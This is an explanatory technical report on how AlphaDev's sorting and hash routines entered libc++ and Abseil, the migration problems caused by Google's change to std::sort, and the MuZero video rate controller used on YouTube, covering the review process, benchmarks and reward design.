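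AlphaDev found a decoder with 27 instructions, compared with 31 in the human benchmark, that ran about three times as fast when there was a single value to decode. It uses one addition to both test and clear the marker digit. The researchers checked the decoder on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses. Because a decoder depends on every digit, no small set of examples can represent all of the roughly one trillion patterns that five bytes can hold, and a mistake on a rare pattern could have passed all 80 tests. Proving the decoder correct would take a mathematical argument or a much larger test. Mankowitz and colleagues presented the decoder as evidence that AlphaDev can handle other kinds of problem, and did not report adding it to Protocol Buffers.

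### From assembly to C++

AlphaDev's assembly code only works on x86 processors, so LLVM could not use it directly in libc++, which also has to run on phones and other devices with ARM processors. The researchers worked out what the assembly did and rewrote it as C++, which a compiler can translate for both kinds of processor.

The libc++ code for sort 5 is based on a 43-instruction program rather than AlphaDev's shortest, because the longer program gave more efficient C++. The C++ version is also easy to follow. It consists of three ordinary comparators and three uses of `__partially_sorted_swap`, each of which does the work of two comparators with one fewer instruction, reducing the total from 46 to 43. For sort 4, where AlphaDev had only equalled the human benchmark, the code uses an ordinary network of five comparators without the swap move.

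The rewriting also meant that the number of instructions was no longer guaranteed. The C++ code selects one of two values based on a comparison, and the compiler decides whether to use a conditional move or a branch. A different compiler, or a new version of the same one, could make the routines slower, though it should not make them incorrect.

### Eleven weeks of review

Marco Gelmi, one of AlphaDev's developers, submitted the code to LLVM's public review system on 24 January 2022 as patch D118029. In *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, Gelmi (2022) stated that reinforcement learning had generated the functions, and he linked to benchmark results for Intel, AMD and ARM processors. DeepMind did not publish its paper until June 2023, so the reviewers relied on the code and the benchmarks. The first version of the patch changed only the file with the sorting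 code and added no tests.

Two days later Nikolas Klauser (2022) replied that the benchmarks for four items were "generally pretty bad", and asked whether anything could improve them. He also asked why the new functions handled only whole numbers. He thought from the compiler's output that floating-point numbers would benefit too, though he had not run a benchmark. He said he had not yet looked closely at the logic.

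Arthur O'Dwyer (2022) had also noticed the size-4 results, but assumed that nobody cared how fast std::sort was on such tiny lists. He was willing to lose some speed there to sort long lists faster. He wrote that he had "just glanced briefly" at the code itself.

On 1 February, Gelmi answered the question about size 4. He explained that the new code was fast on lists in random order and looked slow only when the benchmark sorted the same ordering repeatedly. A processor predicts which way a branch will go and loses time when the prediction is wrong. The old code has branches, so it runs best when the order never changes and the predictions are nearly always right. On random lists, many predictions are wrong, which slows the old code. The new code avoids this because it has no branches. Gelmi suspected that real programs rarely use std::sort on the same pattern repeatedly, but the benchmark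 could not show whether this is true.

The most serious problem the reviewers found was in how the new functions handled comparators, not in the sorting networks. A comparator is code that decides which of two items comes first, and a program that calls std::sort can supply its own. On 10 February O'Dwyer pointed out that the new functions copied the comparator every time they passed it on. The list would usually still come out in the right order, but copying can be slow, and a comparator that counts its comparisons would give the wrong total if the counting happened in a copy. libc++ had a test for this mistake, and O'Dwyer asked why it was not failing. He guessed that the test's data never reached the new code, and asked for a regression test to catch the mistake if it came back.

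The old test file supports his guess. The test always sorted ten memory addresses, but the new functions handled only numbers. Gelmi had added the test file to the patch by the next day. In the final patch, the test can use different types of items and also sorts lists of exactly three, four and five items.

Gelmi also strengthened the main test of std::sort before the patch went in. The test already tried every ordering of up to eight items, but it only checked that the output was in order, so a faulty routine that turned (3, 1, 2) into (1, 2, 2) would have passed. Code that uses conditional moves can easily lose one item and duplicate another, because each move overwrites a value. The new version also checks that the output has the same items as the input.

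On 6 April Louis Dionne (2022) approved the patch, calling it a "no-brainer" now that the new functions ran only with a few comparators that would certainly benefit. In the final version, the functions sort integers and floating-point numbers in ordinary ascending or descending order, and everything else still uses the old code. The copy-counting test uses its own comparator, so it no longer reaches the new sorting steps and instead covers the code that chooses between the old and new routines. Klauser added the patch to LLVM on 8 April.

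The restriction also reduced the risk to other software. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (2022) describes how changes to std::sort can expose bugs in the programs that call it. But a program can't tell which of two equal integers came first, because they are identical.

### What the reviewers relied on

Most of the reviewers' comments were about which data types the new functions should handle, how they passed the comparator, whether they followed the project's style and whether the tests covered them. None of these comments required knowledge of how AlphaDev worked. LLVM's record of the patch names Dionne and Klauser as reviewers, and neither co-wrote the AlphaDev paper.

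For the sorting logic, the tests were stronger evidence than a careful reading would have been. Testing all 541 orderings of five items would expose a conditional move that overwrites a value too early, which a reader could easily miss, so O'Dwyer's brief glance was less worrying than it sounds. However, the original tests could not have revealed the comparator problem, and it took someone who knew the library to notice it.

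The reviewers were less protected against a mistake about speed than one about correctness, because the project's tests check only correctness and DeepMind had run the benchmarks on its own machines. For example, Klauser reasonably expected a speedup for floating-point numbers, and the final patch covered them, but DeepMind's later published figures show that sorting became slightly slower for most lists of floating-point numbers on one Intel processor.

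### How much faster std::sort became

Mankowitz and colleagues report improvements of up to 70 per cent for lists of five items and about 1.7 per cent for lists of more than 250,000. Their detailed results, from libc++'s own benchmark, vary with the processor and the type of number. The table shows the change in running time from the old code, so negative figures are improvements.

| Processor and type of number | 5 items | 16 items | 1,024 items | 262,144 items |
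|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake, 32-bit whole numbers | −70.9% | −9.1% | −2.8% | −1.0% |
| ARMv8, 32-bit whole numbers | −61.0% | −4.6% | −2.6% | −1.7% |
| AMD Zen 2, 32-bit whole numbers | −69.7% | −2.7% | −0.7% | no clear change |
| Intel Skylake, floating-point | −71.1% | +2.1% | +0.5% | +1.2% |
| ARMv8, floating-point | −59.2% | −3.8% | −2.6% | −1.6% |
| AMD Zen 2, floating-point | −78.6% | −9.7% | −2.0% | −0.8% |

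Cutting a routine's running time by 70 per cent makes it more than three times as fast. The gain shrinks on longer lists because std::sort spends most of its time splitting them into pieces, which AlphaDev's code doesn't affect. The 1.7 per cent figure is for 32-bit whole numbers on the ARM processor. Results for lists of that length ranged from 2.8 per cent faster (64-bit whole numbers on the AMD processor) to 1.2 per cent slower.

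These figures compare the new code with libc++'s old routines, which had branches, not with the 18-instruction sorting network that served as the human benchmark for sort 3. Most of the gain on short lists probably came from removing the branches. Sort 4 is good evidence for this, because its new version has no swap move and is no shorter than the human benchmark, yet it took 58 to 70 per cent less time than the old code on 32-bit integers.

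Whether small sorts help depends on the program that uses them. Tunney's own sorting function processed 255 megabytes a second on her Intel computer with the new routines, and 275 when she used a simpler method for the short pieces instead. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025), however, reports that AlphaDev's sorts of six, seven and eight items consistently sped up merge sort, another standard method, on lists of 10,000 to a million items. Most of the variable sorts in the same experiments made no significant difference.

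### Were the algorithms new?

Programmers were using branch-free sorting networks for short lists before AlphaDev. *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (2015) showed how to turn such networks into efficient code and found further evidence that they are useful for the short pieces in quicksort, which std::sort builds on. *Engineering Faster Sorters for Small Sets of Items* (2020) compared many versions for 2 to 16 items, with several ways of writing the conditional swap. libc++ could have adopted this approach years earlier and gotten most of the speed gain on short lists.

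There is stronger evidence that the swap move is new. Tunney, who writes C libraries, credited DeepMind with discovering that the copy was unnecessary. She was not surprised that people had overlooked this for decades, because the instruction looks as if it does something. The move removes only one of the 18 instructions in sort 3.

Mankowitz and colleagues also made the stronger claim that no program for sort 3 has fewer than 17 instructions. They based it on a brute-force search that covered about 10³² programs and took more than three days. Within weeks of publication, *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gave two counterexamples. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop, so some of them run more than once. The other has 15 instructions and no branches. It compares the three items, combines the results into a single number, and uses that number to look up each item's position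 in a small table.

Neri's second program uses instructions that AlphaDev's programs did not, and it also needs the table. The original claim may well be true for the limited set of instructions available to AlphaDev, but the paper stated it without that condition.

Neri also wrote a plain C++ version of sort 3, which he described as straightforward and probably not original. It compiled to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, but ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast, depending on the compiler and processor. His result shows that the shortest program need not be the fastest, even among programs without branches. It does not show that the libc++ version is slow, because he compared his code with AlphaDev's assembly code and not with the C++ in the library.

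Later work also weakened the case for using a neural network on this problem. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, wrote a systematic search that builds programs one instruction at a time, merges those that behave identically and drops unpromising ones. On an ordinary laptop, it found a sort 3 in 0.1 seconds, a sort 4 in 2.4 seconds and a sort 5 in 11 minutes. They put AlphaDev's times at about 6 minutes, 30 minutes and 17 hours, on a cluster of Google's specialised chips. They took those times from published reports because DeepMind had not released AlphaDev's code. They also designed their search specifically for sorting, after AlphaDev had shown that shorter programs existed.

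A systematic search can also settle questions that AlphaDev could not. Ullrich and Hack listed all 5,602 shortest programs for sort 3, within a set of instructions like AlphaDev's, and timed them to pick the fastest. For sort 4, they used two weeks of computing time to prove that no program with 19 instructions works, not counting loads and stores. The minimum is therefore 20, or 28 with the four loads and four stores. AlphaDev did not beat the human benchmark for sort 4 because no shorter program exists with those instructions.

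### The code in libc++ today

The routines are still in libc++. According to LLVM's change history, in August 2024 Klauser removed the extra functions that had chosen between the old and new routines and let the compiler choose based on the data type. The comparators and the swap move kept their 2022 form, except that they now also indicate whether they changed the order of the list.

The old routines are still in the same file. A C++ program that sorts a list of prices as plain numbers uses the code that came from AlphaDev. If the same program sorts customers' names, or sorts the prices with its own comparison rule, it uses the older code with branches.

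## What happens to dependent programs when library code changes

The tests for AlphaDev's sorting routines checked that each list came out in order with nothing missing. Programs that call a library can depend on more than that, often without their programmers knowing. When Google's engineers set out to replace the main part of std::sort, which splits long lists into pieces, they found that a couple of thousand of Google's tests depended on details of the old algorithm. Fixing those tests took about a year, although the new algorithm, which was designed by people, sorted correctly. Danila Kutenin, one of the engineers, describes the work in *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond*.

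### The order of equal items

A C++ program can sort items by comparing only part of each one. Suppose a shop sorts its orders by date, and Ana and Ben ordered on the same day. The C++ standard doesn't specify whose order std::sort puts first. But a given version of std::sort always returns the same result for the same list, so other code can come to rely on that result.

Many of the affected tests were *golden tests*, which save a program's output and compare later output with the saved copy. If the saved copy lists Ana before Ben and a new std::sort puts Ben first, the test fails, although both orders are correct. Kutenin points out that a golden test shows only that the output has changed. Someone who knows the program has to decide whether the change matters, so Google could not automate most of the repairs.

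Programmers call this pattern Hyrum's law, after the software engineer Hyrum Wright. He observed that once an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever its developers promise in the documentation.

A library change can do more harm than causing a test to fail. In one of Kutenin's examples, a compression program uses std::sort and compares a checksum (a short number calculated from the data) with one from another service. If only one of the two has the new std::sort, the checksums may differ although neither service is faulty, and the mismatch could cause errors or even data loss. A staged rollout normally limits harm, but here it can create the problem because old and new versions run side by side. In a couple of places, the engineers added a copy of the old sorting code so that teams could switch when they were ready.

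### Finding the dependence by shuffling

The engineers looked for these problems before the switch by shuffling each list just before sorting it. Shuffling changes a program's output only if the program depends on the order of equal items.

They added this option to libc++'s debug mode, which programmers use for testing, because shuffling every list would slow a live service too much. The shuffle takes its random seed from the memory address of a variable, which many operating systems change each time a program starts. A test that depends on the order of equal items therefore passes on some runs and fails on others. If only two items tie, the test passes by luck about half the time, so ten runs would miss about one such test in a thousand. Google ran all its tests dozens of times.

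A failing test did not show which of a program's many sorting calls was to blame. The engineers wrote a tool that recorded where each call came from, then replaced the calls one at a time with std::stable_sort, which keeps equal items in their original order. If the test then passed, they had probably found the culprit. Some teams kept std::stable_sort, although it was 10 to 15 per cent slower and needed extra memory. Others asked for a different fix. (Python, Java and Rust avoid the problem by making the stable version the default.)

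Shuffling also exposed ordinary bugs. The function std::nth_element puts the item of a given rank where a full sort would put it and guarantees little about the order of the rest. To find the median of an even number of items, a program needs the two in the middle. Some programs called std::nth_element once for each and read both results only after the second call, which may have moved the first item. These programs often gave the right answer because the old code tended to leave nearby items almost in order. Kutenin counts several hundred bugs found during the project, some of them critical.

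### Comparators that work on 30 items and fail on 31

The most dangerous bugs were in comparators that programmers had written themselves. C++ requires a comparator to be a *strict weak ordering*, which means that it must follow four rules:

1. No item comes before itself.
2. Two items cannot each come before the other.
3. If a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c.
4. If a ties with b and b ties with c, then a ties with c.

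A programmer can easily break the first two rules by writing "at most" instead of "less than". A price of 5 then comes before another price of 5, and also before itself.

With the old std::sort, the mistake went unnoticed on short lists. For up to 30 simple items, such as numbers, the function used insertion sort, which moves each item left until it reaches its place and checks for the start of the list as it goes. For longer lists, it chose one item, the *pivot*, and scanned for the first item that did not come before it. With a valid comparator, this scan stops at the pivot at the latest, because no item comes before itself, so the code did not check for the end of the list. If 31 prices are all equal, the faulty comparator returns "yes" every time, and the scan runs past the end of the list into other memory, which can crash the program.

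Programmers usually test sorting on a few items, so an invalid comparator can easily reach a live service, where an attacker could use it to crash the program. Kutenin has reported that invalid comparators cause an outage somewhere at Google every few months.

Breaking the fourth rule usually has milder effects. Suppose a comparator treats two measurements as tied if they differ by at most 1. Then 1.0 ties with 1.8, and 1.8 ties with 2.6, but 1.0 comes before 2.6. The sorted list will probably be in the wrong order. With fewer than seven items the order may still be correct, so small tests are again misleading.

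### The new algorithm

Nilay Vaish (2022) submitted the new algorithm to LLVM as patch D122780, *Modify std::sort*. When sorting numbers, the algorithm compares a block of items with the pivot and records each result as one bit before moving the items. This avoids most of the branches that slow a processor down when it mispredicts them.

Vaish compared the new code with a version of std::sort that already included AlphaDev's routines. On an Intel processor, the new code took 45 per cent less time to sort 262,144 random 32-bit whole numbers, but it took 23 per cent more time if the numbers were already in order and 76 per cent more if they were all the same.

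Louis Dionne, who had approved AlphaDev's patch, was unsure whether to accept this trade-off. Vaish calculated a weighted average that showed an improvement of about 16 per cent, but it gave random lists far more weight than the others, and he acknowledged choosing the weights without data. Marco Gelmi, who had submitted AlphaDev's code, argued that the percentages made the slowdowns look more important than they were, since a sorted list takes about 1 nanosecond per item and a random one about 64. Dionne accepted the patch in November 2022. Before it went in, engineers also measured its effect on mobile app size. It added about 66 kilobytes to Chrome for Android, an increase the Chrome team accepted.

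The new algorithm appeared in LLVM 16 in March 2023, and within days Dionne proposed removing it. He explains in *Revert the bitset sort optimization* (2023) that programs with invalid comparators could now read memory outside the list. The old code had the same weakness, but the new code could expose it on shorter lists. After the algorithm splits the list around a pivot, every item to the right of the pivot is at least as large as the pivot. An insertion sort on that part can therefore skip the check for the start of the list, because an item moving left should stop at the pivot. With an invalid comparator, the item may move past the pivot, and the sort may then read memory before the start of the list.

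In the discussion of Dionne's patch, Kutenin warned that going back to the old code would only hide the problem from people who sort short lists. Dionne did not dispute this, but he was willing to keep shipping the "same slightly broken std::sort" for a while. Existing programs seemed to work with it, and he did not want to break them without giving their owners a way to find the mistake. Dionne removed the new algorithm from LLVM 16 on 3 April. It stayed in the development version, and the project added checks to it before LLVM 17.

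### Ordering checks and hardening

Dionne first added assertions, which stop the program if std::sort is about to read outside the list. He estimated that 99.9 per cent of users would not benefit, because libc++'s assertions were off by default. The assertions also broke some existing programs, and in May 2023 he added a workaround to give their owners time to adapt, according to LLVM's change history.

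A bounds check detects a dangerous read but not the faulty comparator behind it. Checking the third and fourth rules directly requires examining every group of three items, which is a million ordered triples for a list of 100. *Add strict weak ordering checks to sorting algorithms* (Kutenin, 2023) uses a method whose running time grows with the square of the number of items instead of the cube, and applies it to at most 100 items. The method shows that a comparator is inconsistent, but it does not always identify the three items that prove it.

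Dionne asked why std::sort needed three overlapping checks, since libc++ already had one that tested each comparison in both directions. Nikolas Klauser, who had also reviewed AlphaDev's patch, replied that they complemented one another. The assertions are cheap but miss many ordering mistakes, while the new check catches many of them but is too slow to cover a long list. He saw no use in combining the assertions with the other two checks, but no harm either. In January 2024 the project settled which check runs in which mode, as LLVM's change history describes:

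| Check | What it detects | Cost | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds assertions | A read outside the list | Low | Fast hardening |
| Comparing each pair both ways | Two items that each come before the other | Up to twice as many comparisons | Debug |
| Ordering check | Inconsistencies among up to 100 sorted items | High | Debug |

The hardening mode has low enough overhead for live services. In *Practical Security in Production*, Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov (2025) describe how Google worked with Apple on the implementation of hardened libc++ and introduced it across the company. They argue for running the checks in production as well as in testing. Production checks are useful for catching invalid comparators, which may fail only on lists longer than any the programmers tested.

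### How much of this applies to AlphaDev's code

Most of these faults could not have come from AlphaDev's routines, because they never run with a user-written comparator and have no loop that could run past the end of a list. The sort 3 routine reads and writes three fixed positions, whatever the comparisons return. The order of equal whole numbers cannot matter, because they are indistinguishable.

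Floating-point numbers are an exception because they include two zeros, −0 and +0. They compare as equal but are stored differently, and dividing 1 by them gives minus infinity and plus infinity. The old sort 3 left the already ordered list (−0, +0, 1) alone, while AlphaDev's version returns (+0, −0, 1). In its last step, `__partially_sorted_swap` moves the second item into first place unless the item compared with it is strictly smaller, so equal items change places. Both results are correctly sorted, but a golden test that prints the list or a checksum of its bytes would detect the difference.

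The "not a number" value, NaN, can also end up in a different place, because it appears to tie with everything, which breaks the fourth rule. The old sort 3 left (NaN, 1, 2) unchanged, whereas AlphaDev's returns (1, NaN, 2). NaN can cause worse trouble in the longer algorithm around AlphaDev's routines, where a scan with no bounds check may not stop if NaN becomes the pivot.

Kutenin mentions no program that broke because of AlphaDev's code. This is weak evidence that none did, because he wrote in April 2022, the same month LLVM accepted the code. But the known differences occur only with unusual numbers, so a migration on the scale of Google's is unlikely.

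Users can also notice changes in speed. Klauser's August 2024 cleanup of the sorting code affected how the library selects AlphaDev's routines but did not change what std::sort guarantees. Dionne reverted it in September because some sorting had become slower. According to LLVM's change history, Klauser restored it in October, after it emerged that the cleanup slowed sorting of short lists but corrected an earlier slowdown on longer ones.

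### AlphaDev's hash function

Google also used AlphaDev to improve a hash function, which turns a piece of data, or *key*, into a fixed-size number. Programs use hash functions to find data quickly. To look up a customer called "Jane Doe", a program hashes her name and uses the resulting number to choose a slot in a table, instead of searching the whole list.

Mankowitz and Michi (2023) report in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* that AlphaDev found a hashing function that was 30 per cent faster for keys of 9 to 16 bytes. That range includes "Jane A. Doe", which takes 11 bytes, but not "Jane Doe", which takes 8. The function was added to Abseil, Google's public collection of C++ code, in January 2023. The 30 per cent applies only to hashing keys in that range, so a program that spends 2 per cent of its time on this would gain well under 1 per cent overall.

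Hashing had more room for improvement on keys longer than 8 bytes than on shorter ones. Processors usually handle 8 bytes at a time, and hashing a key of up to 8 bytes already took only about three instructions. Longer keys needed two multiplications. AlphaDev's version used one multiplication and rotated half of the key by 53 places. A rotation shifts a number's binary digits along and moves those that fall off one end to the other.

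### Why a hash function has no complete test

A sorting routine has one correct output for each list of whole numbers, and 541 orderings are enough to test a routine for five items. A hash function should spread keys evenly, so that different keys seldom get the same number, but no particular number is correct for a given key. When two keys do get the same number, which is called a *collision*, the program must compare the keys themselves to find the right one. Collisions therefore slow a properly written hash table, but they do not make it return the wrong record.

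Some collisions are unavoidable because there are 2¹²⁸ possible 16-byte keys but only 2⁶⁴ possible hash values, an average of 2⁶⁴ keys per value. If the function spread its keys perfectly at random, a table of a million keys would have less than one chance in 30 million of containing two with the same 64-bit hash. Engineers can test whether a function comes close to this on sample keys, but 2¹²⁸ keys are far too many to try, and the keys in real programs are not random.

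SMHasher, a widely used set of tests, checks hash functions for common weaknesses, such as giving similar keys similar hashes. An engineer who reviewed AlphaDev's function said that it almost passed SMHasher and spread keys from real workloads well. Google judged the function good enough to try in production and did not have to withdraw it.

Critics objected that a hash function tuned to a set of tests may do badly on keys that the tests leave out. They preferred functions with a proof that any two different keys, chosen before the function's random starting number, are unlikely to collide. Some fast hash functions have such a proof, but AlphaDev's did not. Whether this matters depends on who supplies the keys. An accidental cluster of collisions slows one table a little, but an attacker who can predict collisions may send thousands of colliding keys and halt a service.

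### Hash values that nobody should rely on

Abseil makes its hash values hard to depend on. According to its documentation, the hash of the number 9 is likely to differ between two running programs and may differ between separately loaded libraries within one program. Abseil starts its hash calculation with a number taken from the memory address of a variable, the same source of randomness that Google used to shuffle lists. On systems that do not randomize addresses, that number will probably change only when someone rebuilds the program.

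Abseil's hashing has a random start, so a test that expects a particular hash value tends to fail soon after someone writes it, instead of years later when the library changes. According to comments in Abseil's code, this is the purpose of the random start, which is not currently a security feature.

Later versions of Abseil have replaced AlphaDev's formula. On many processors, the newer code for 9 to 16 bytes splits the key into two overlapping 8-byte parts, a and b, and calculates

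(s XOR a) × (k XOR b)

where s depends on the random start and the key's length, and k is a fixed constant. XOR compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 where they differ. The function then combines the upper and lower halves of the product. On processors with a suitable checksum instruction, Abseil uses a different method.

The newer formula has collisions that anyone can work out. If b equals k, the second bracket is zero, so the result is zero whatever a is. In 16-byte keys, a and b do not overlap, so 2⁶⁴ different keys share one hash value, regardless of the random start. The developers knew about this weakness, which random keys will almost never reveal, and accepted it. A comment in their code gives the chance of a zero bracket as 1 in 2⁶⁴ for each side.

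Mankowitz and Michi estimated in 2023 that programs were using AlphaDev's hash function trillions of times a day. That estimate does not apply to the current Abseil library, but programs built with older versions still contain the function.

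## MuZero rate control on YouTube

In February 2022, DeepMind announced that YouTube had begun compressing some of its videos with a rate controller trained with MuZero. Mandhane and colleagues call it MuZero-RC and describe in detail how they trained and tested a research version. Google and DeepMind have published far less about the version that YouTube uses.

### Two passes over each video

A program called an encoder compresses a video, and the viewer's device decompresses it. The researchers worked with libvpx, an open-source encoder for the VP9 format. Neighbouring frames usually look alike, so the encoder predicts most frames from ones it has already encoded and stores only the differences.

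Video-on-demand services often run libvpx in two passes. In the first pass, the encoder scans the whole video, divides each frame into blocks of 16×16 pixels, and measures how well it can predict each block from the same frame and from other frames. It records statistics such as the average prediction error and the amount of motion. In the second pass, it uses these statistics to place *key frames*, which later frames refer to, and to insert *alternate reference frames*, which are hidden from viewers and help predict the visible frames. Then it encodes the frames one after another.

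During this second pass, the rate controller chooses a quantisation parameter (QP) for each frame before the encoder compresses it. The QP is a whole number from 0 to 255 that sets how coarsely the encoder rounds the numbers it stores. To encode 37 with a rounding step of 4, the encoder stores 9, which the viewer's device turns back into 36. With a step of 20, it stores 2, which becomes 40. A higher QP means a larger step, so the frame takes fewer bits but looks less like the original.

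The controller has to keep each clip within a limited number of bits. A five-second clip with a target of 512 kilobits per second (kbps) has 2,560 kilobits for about 150 frames, or about 17 kilobits per frame. Dividing them evenly would be wasteful, because a still shot of a person talking needs far fewer bits than a football match. If a clip starts with the person talking and ends with the match, a controller that uses bits freely at the start will have too few left for the match. Reference frames often need extra bits, because any error in them carries over to the frames predicted from them.

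Mandhane and colleagues state the task as maximising the quality of the encoded video while keeping its bitrate at or below the target. They measure quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where MSE is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the compressed ones. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so a PSNR of 36 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 4 levels, and 30 dB to about 8.

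Before each decision, the network receives the first-pass statistics for every frame in the clip, the results for the frames encoded so far, the position and type of the next frame, the clip's length and the target bitrate. It then gives each of the 256 possible QPs a probability. The network chooses only the QP, and libvpx does the rest of the encoding.

The researchers trained the model to make MuZero's usual predictions and also to predict the latest frame's size in bits and PSNR, and the whole clip's final bitrate and PSNR. They found these extra predictions crucial for learning how the encoder responds to each choice.

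### A reward for beating earlier attempts

Encoding a video yields a quality and a size, not a win or a loss like a game of chess. A PSNR of 34 dB might be excellent for a crowded concert and poor for a lecture, so a fixed quality threshold would not work. A common alternative is to reward quality and subtract a penalty for exceeding the target, but the right penalty varies with the video and the target. The researchers tried adjusting the penalty during training, but the resulting agent needed 256 per cent more bits than libvpx for the same PSNR and landed within 5 per cent of the target in fewer than 1 per cent of cases.

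They had more success with *self-competition*, in which the agent tries to beat its own record on the same clip. For each combination of clip and target, the training program keeps a running average of the PSNR, P₀, and of the overshoot, O₀. The overshoot is the actual bitrate minus the target, so it is negative when the video comes in under budget. If a new attempt has PSNR P and overshoot O, its reward is

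reward = sgn(P − P₀) · [O ≤ 0 and O₀ ≤ 0] − sgn(max(O, 0) − max(O₀, 0))

Here sgn is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The square bracket equals 1 if both conditions inside it hold and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the target is 512 kbps, and the running averages are P₀ = 36.0 dB and O₀ = −6 kbps. Two new attempts score as follows:

1. The agent encodes the clip at 508 kbps with a PSNR of 36.2 dB. Both overshoots are below zero, so the bracket equals 1 and the first part is sgn(0.2) = +1. The second part is sgn(0 − 0) = 0. The reward is +1, a win.
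2. The agent encodes the clip at 530 kbps with a PSNR of 37.0 dB. The overshoot is 18 kbps, so the bracket equals 0 and the PSNR no longer matters. The second part is sgn(18 − 0) = +1, which the formula subtracts. The reward is −1, a loss, although this picture is better than the first.

If the earlier attempts had exceeded the target by 40 kbps on average, the second attempt would have been a win because it overshot by less. The agent therefore learns to stay within the limit first and then to improve picture quality. As it gets better, the averages it has to beat also improve.

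The reward does not depend on the size of a win, so an improvement of 0.01 dB counts as much as one of 2 dB. This puts easy and difficult clips on an equal footing. Unlike the formula, the published pseudocode counts exact ties as wins. It also gives each new result 90 per cent of the weight in the updated average, so the agent competes mainly with its latest attempt. The agent must encode every clip several times at every target before the averages become a useful standard, and the researchers warn that this may not scale to very large training sets.

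An agent with this reward gains nothing by finishing below the target bitrate. The researchers therefore trained a second version, Augmented MuZero-RC, whose reward uses PSNR − 0.005 × overshoot in place of PSNR. Using 20 kbps less then counts as much as gaining 0.1 dB, which roughly matches VP9's average tradeoff between bitrate and quality in the training clips.

### Savings and overshoots

The agents trained on 20,000 randomly chosen standard-definition (480p) clips, each three to seven seconds long, with target bitrates from 256 to 768 kbps. Training took 15 hours on six of Google's specialised chips, while 3,000 CPU cores encoded the video.

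The researchers evaluated the agents on videos from a public YouTube collection made for testing compression, which they resized to 480p and cut into 3,062 five-second clips. They encoded each clip at nine targets, once with libvpx's default rate control and once with each agent. The nine results for each controller give a curve of PSNR against bitrate. To compare two controllers, the researchers averaged the difference in bitrate at equal PSNR over the range of quality that both curves cover. They repeated the comparison with SSIM and VMAF, which are meant to match perceived quality more closely than PSNR does.

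| Result | libvpx default | MuZero-RC | Augmented MuZero-RC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitrate at equal PSNR | baseline | −4.72% | −6.28% |
| Bitrate at equal SSIM | baseline | −3.68% | −5.11% |
| Bitrate at equal VMAF | baseline | −0.53% | −1.88% |
| Cases over the target | 64.00% | 20.34% | 16.10% |
| Cases over by more than 5% | 6.13% | 2.04% | 2.25% |
| Cases within 5% of the target | 71.34% | 84.14% | 70.12% |

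The agents saved the most bitrate when quality was measured by PSNR, the metric they had trained on. At equal VMAF, the better agent saved less than a third as much as at equal PSNR, and the other saved almost nothing. If VMAF better reflects what viewers notice, they would benefit much less than the headline figure of 6.28 per cent suggests. The researchers did not ask people to rate the videos. They point out that a future reward could use VMAF instead of PSNR.

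The fall in overshoots also matters less because the default controller, which exceeded the target in 64 per cent of cases, usually did so only slightly, and the researchers consider a small overshoot acceptable in practice. Overshoots of more than 5 per cent fell from about 6 per cent of cases to about 2 per cent. The augmented agent finished more than 5 per cent below the target in about 28 per cent of cases, twice as often as the plain agent, as one would expect since it is rewarded for leaving bits unused.

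Some example clips show where the savings came from. In one, the scene changes just before the end. The default controller had nearly used up its bit budget by then and encoded the last few frames badly, whereas MuZero-RC had saved bits over the first 140 frames. In another, MuZero-RC used extra bits on one reference frame, which improved all the frames that followed.

Chenjie Gu, one of the developers, told Fortune magazine that the agent also departed from accepted practice (Kahn, 2022, *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go*). A standard rule of thumb is to give the most bits to the first frame of a scene and to a reference frame about ten frames later. MuZero often favoured only one of the two, because for many scenes the other then needed few bits.

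### A frozen network and recorded videos

All the savings in the table come from the frozen network without tree search. The agent searched only in training, where it ran 200 simulations per QP, or about 30,000 for a clip of 150 frames, which is too slow for practical rate control. The paper does not report how much more the agent would have saved with search, or how long the network takes to make a decision.

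DeepMind announced that the controller was running on "live traffic", meaning videos from YouTube's actual users rather than test clips or live broadcasts. The controller in the paper needs first-pass statistics for the whole clip before it chooses the first QP, which a live broadcast can't provide because its later frames don't exist yet.

*Warehouse-Scale Video Acceleration* (Ranganathan, Stodolsky and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google's system encodes recorded and live video. The encoder can use statistics from an entire recorded video, but it can look only a short way ahead in a live stream, if at all. Processing an uploaded video may take minutes or hours, while parts of the live service have to respond in about 100 milliseconds.

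The controller makes its decisions while YouTube prepares a video, before anyone watches that version, and every viewer who later requests the version receives the same file. A program could therefore inspect the file before YouTube releases it, which leaves more room for checking than the term "online-acting deployment" might suggest. In a live broadcast, a bad frame may reach viewers before any check can finish.

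### What is public about the production version

DeepMind reported an average bitrate reduction of 4 per cent across a large and varied set of YouTube videos, or about 40 megabytes saved per gigabyte of VP9 video. The announcement mentioned only "a portion" of traffic. Anton Zhernov, another of the developers, told Fortune the same day that the system was in use on most YouTube videos, though not all. Neither statement included a percentage for how widely the system was used.

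The 4 per cent saving in production is lower than the 6.28 per cent in the experiment, and DeepMind did not explain the difference. The experiment covered only short clips at one resolution and a narrow range of bitrates, so there was little reason to expect the same figure across YouTube. DeepMind also did not explain how it measured quality in production, which matters because the savings in the experiment depended so much on the quality measure.

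Several other facts that would help in judging the risk are not public:

- which of the two reward formulas the production network was trained with, or whether it used another
- whether the network stays frozen or engineers retrain it from time to time
- whether YouTube introduced it through a staged rollout, and what result would have led to its withdrawal
- how often it makes a video look worse than the default controller would have

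It is also unclear which encoder the MuZero controller works with. DeepMind described its work as an improvement to libvpx, a software encoder. But by 2021, according to Ranganathan and colleagues, YouTube had moved its main upload work from software encoding to a chip of its own design, the video coding unit (VCU). The chip's designers left rate control in software on the host computer so that engineers could keep improving it. A trained network could therefore choose QPs for the chip too, but Google has not said whether the MuZero controller does.

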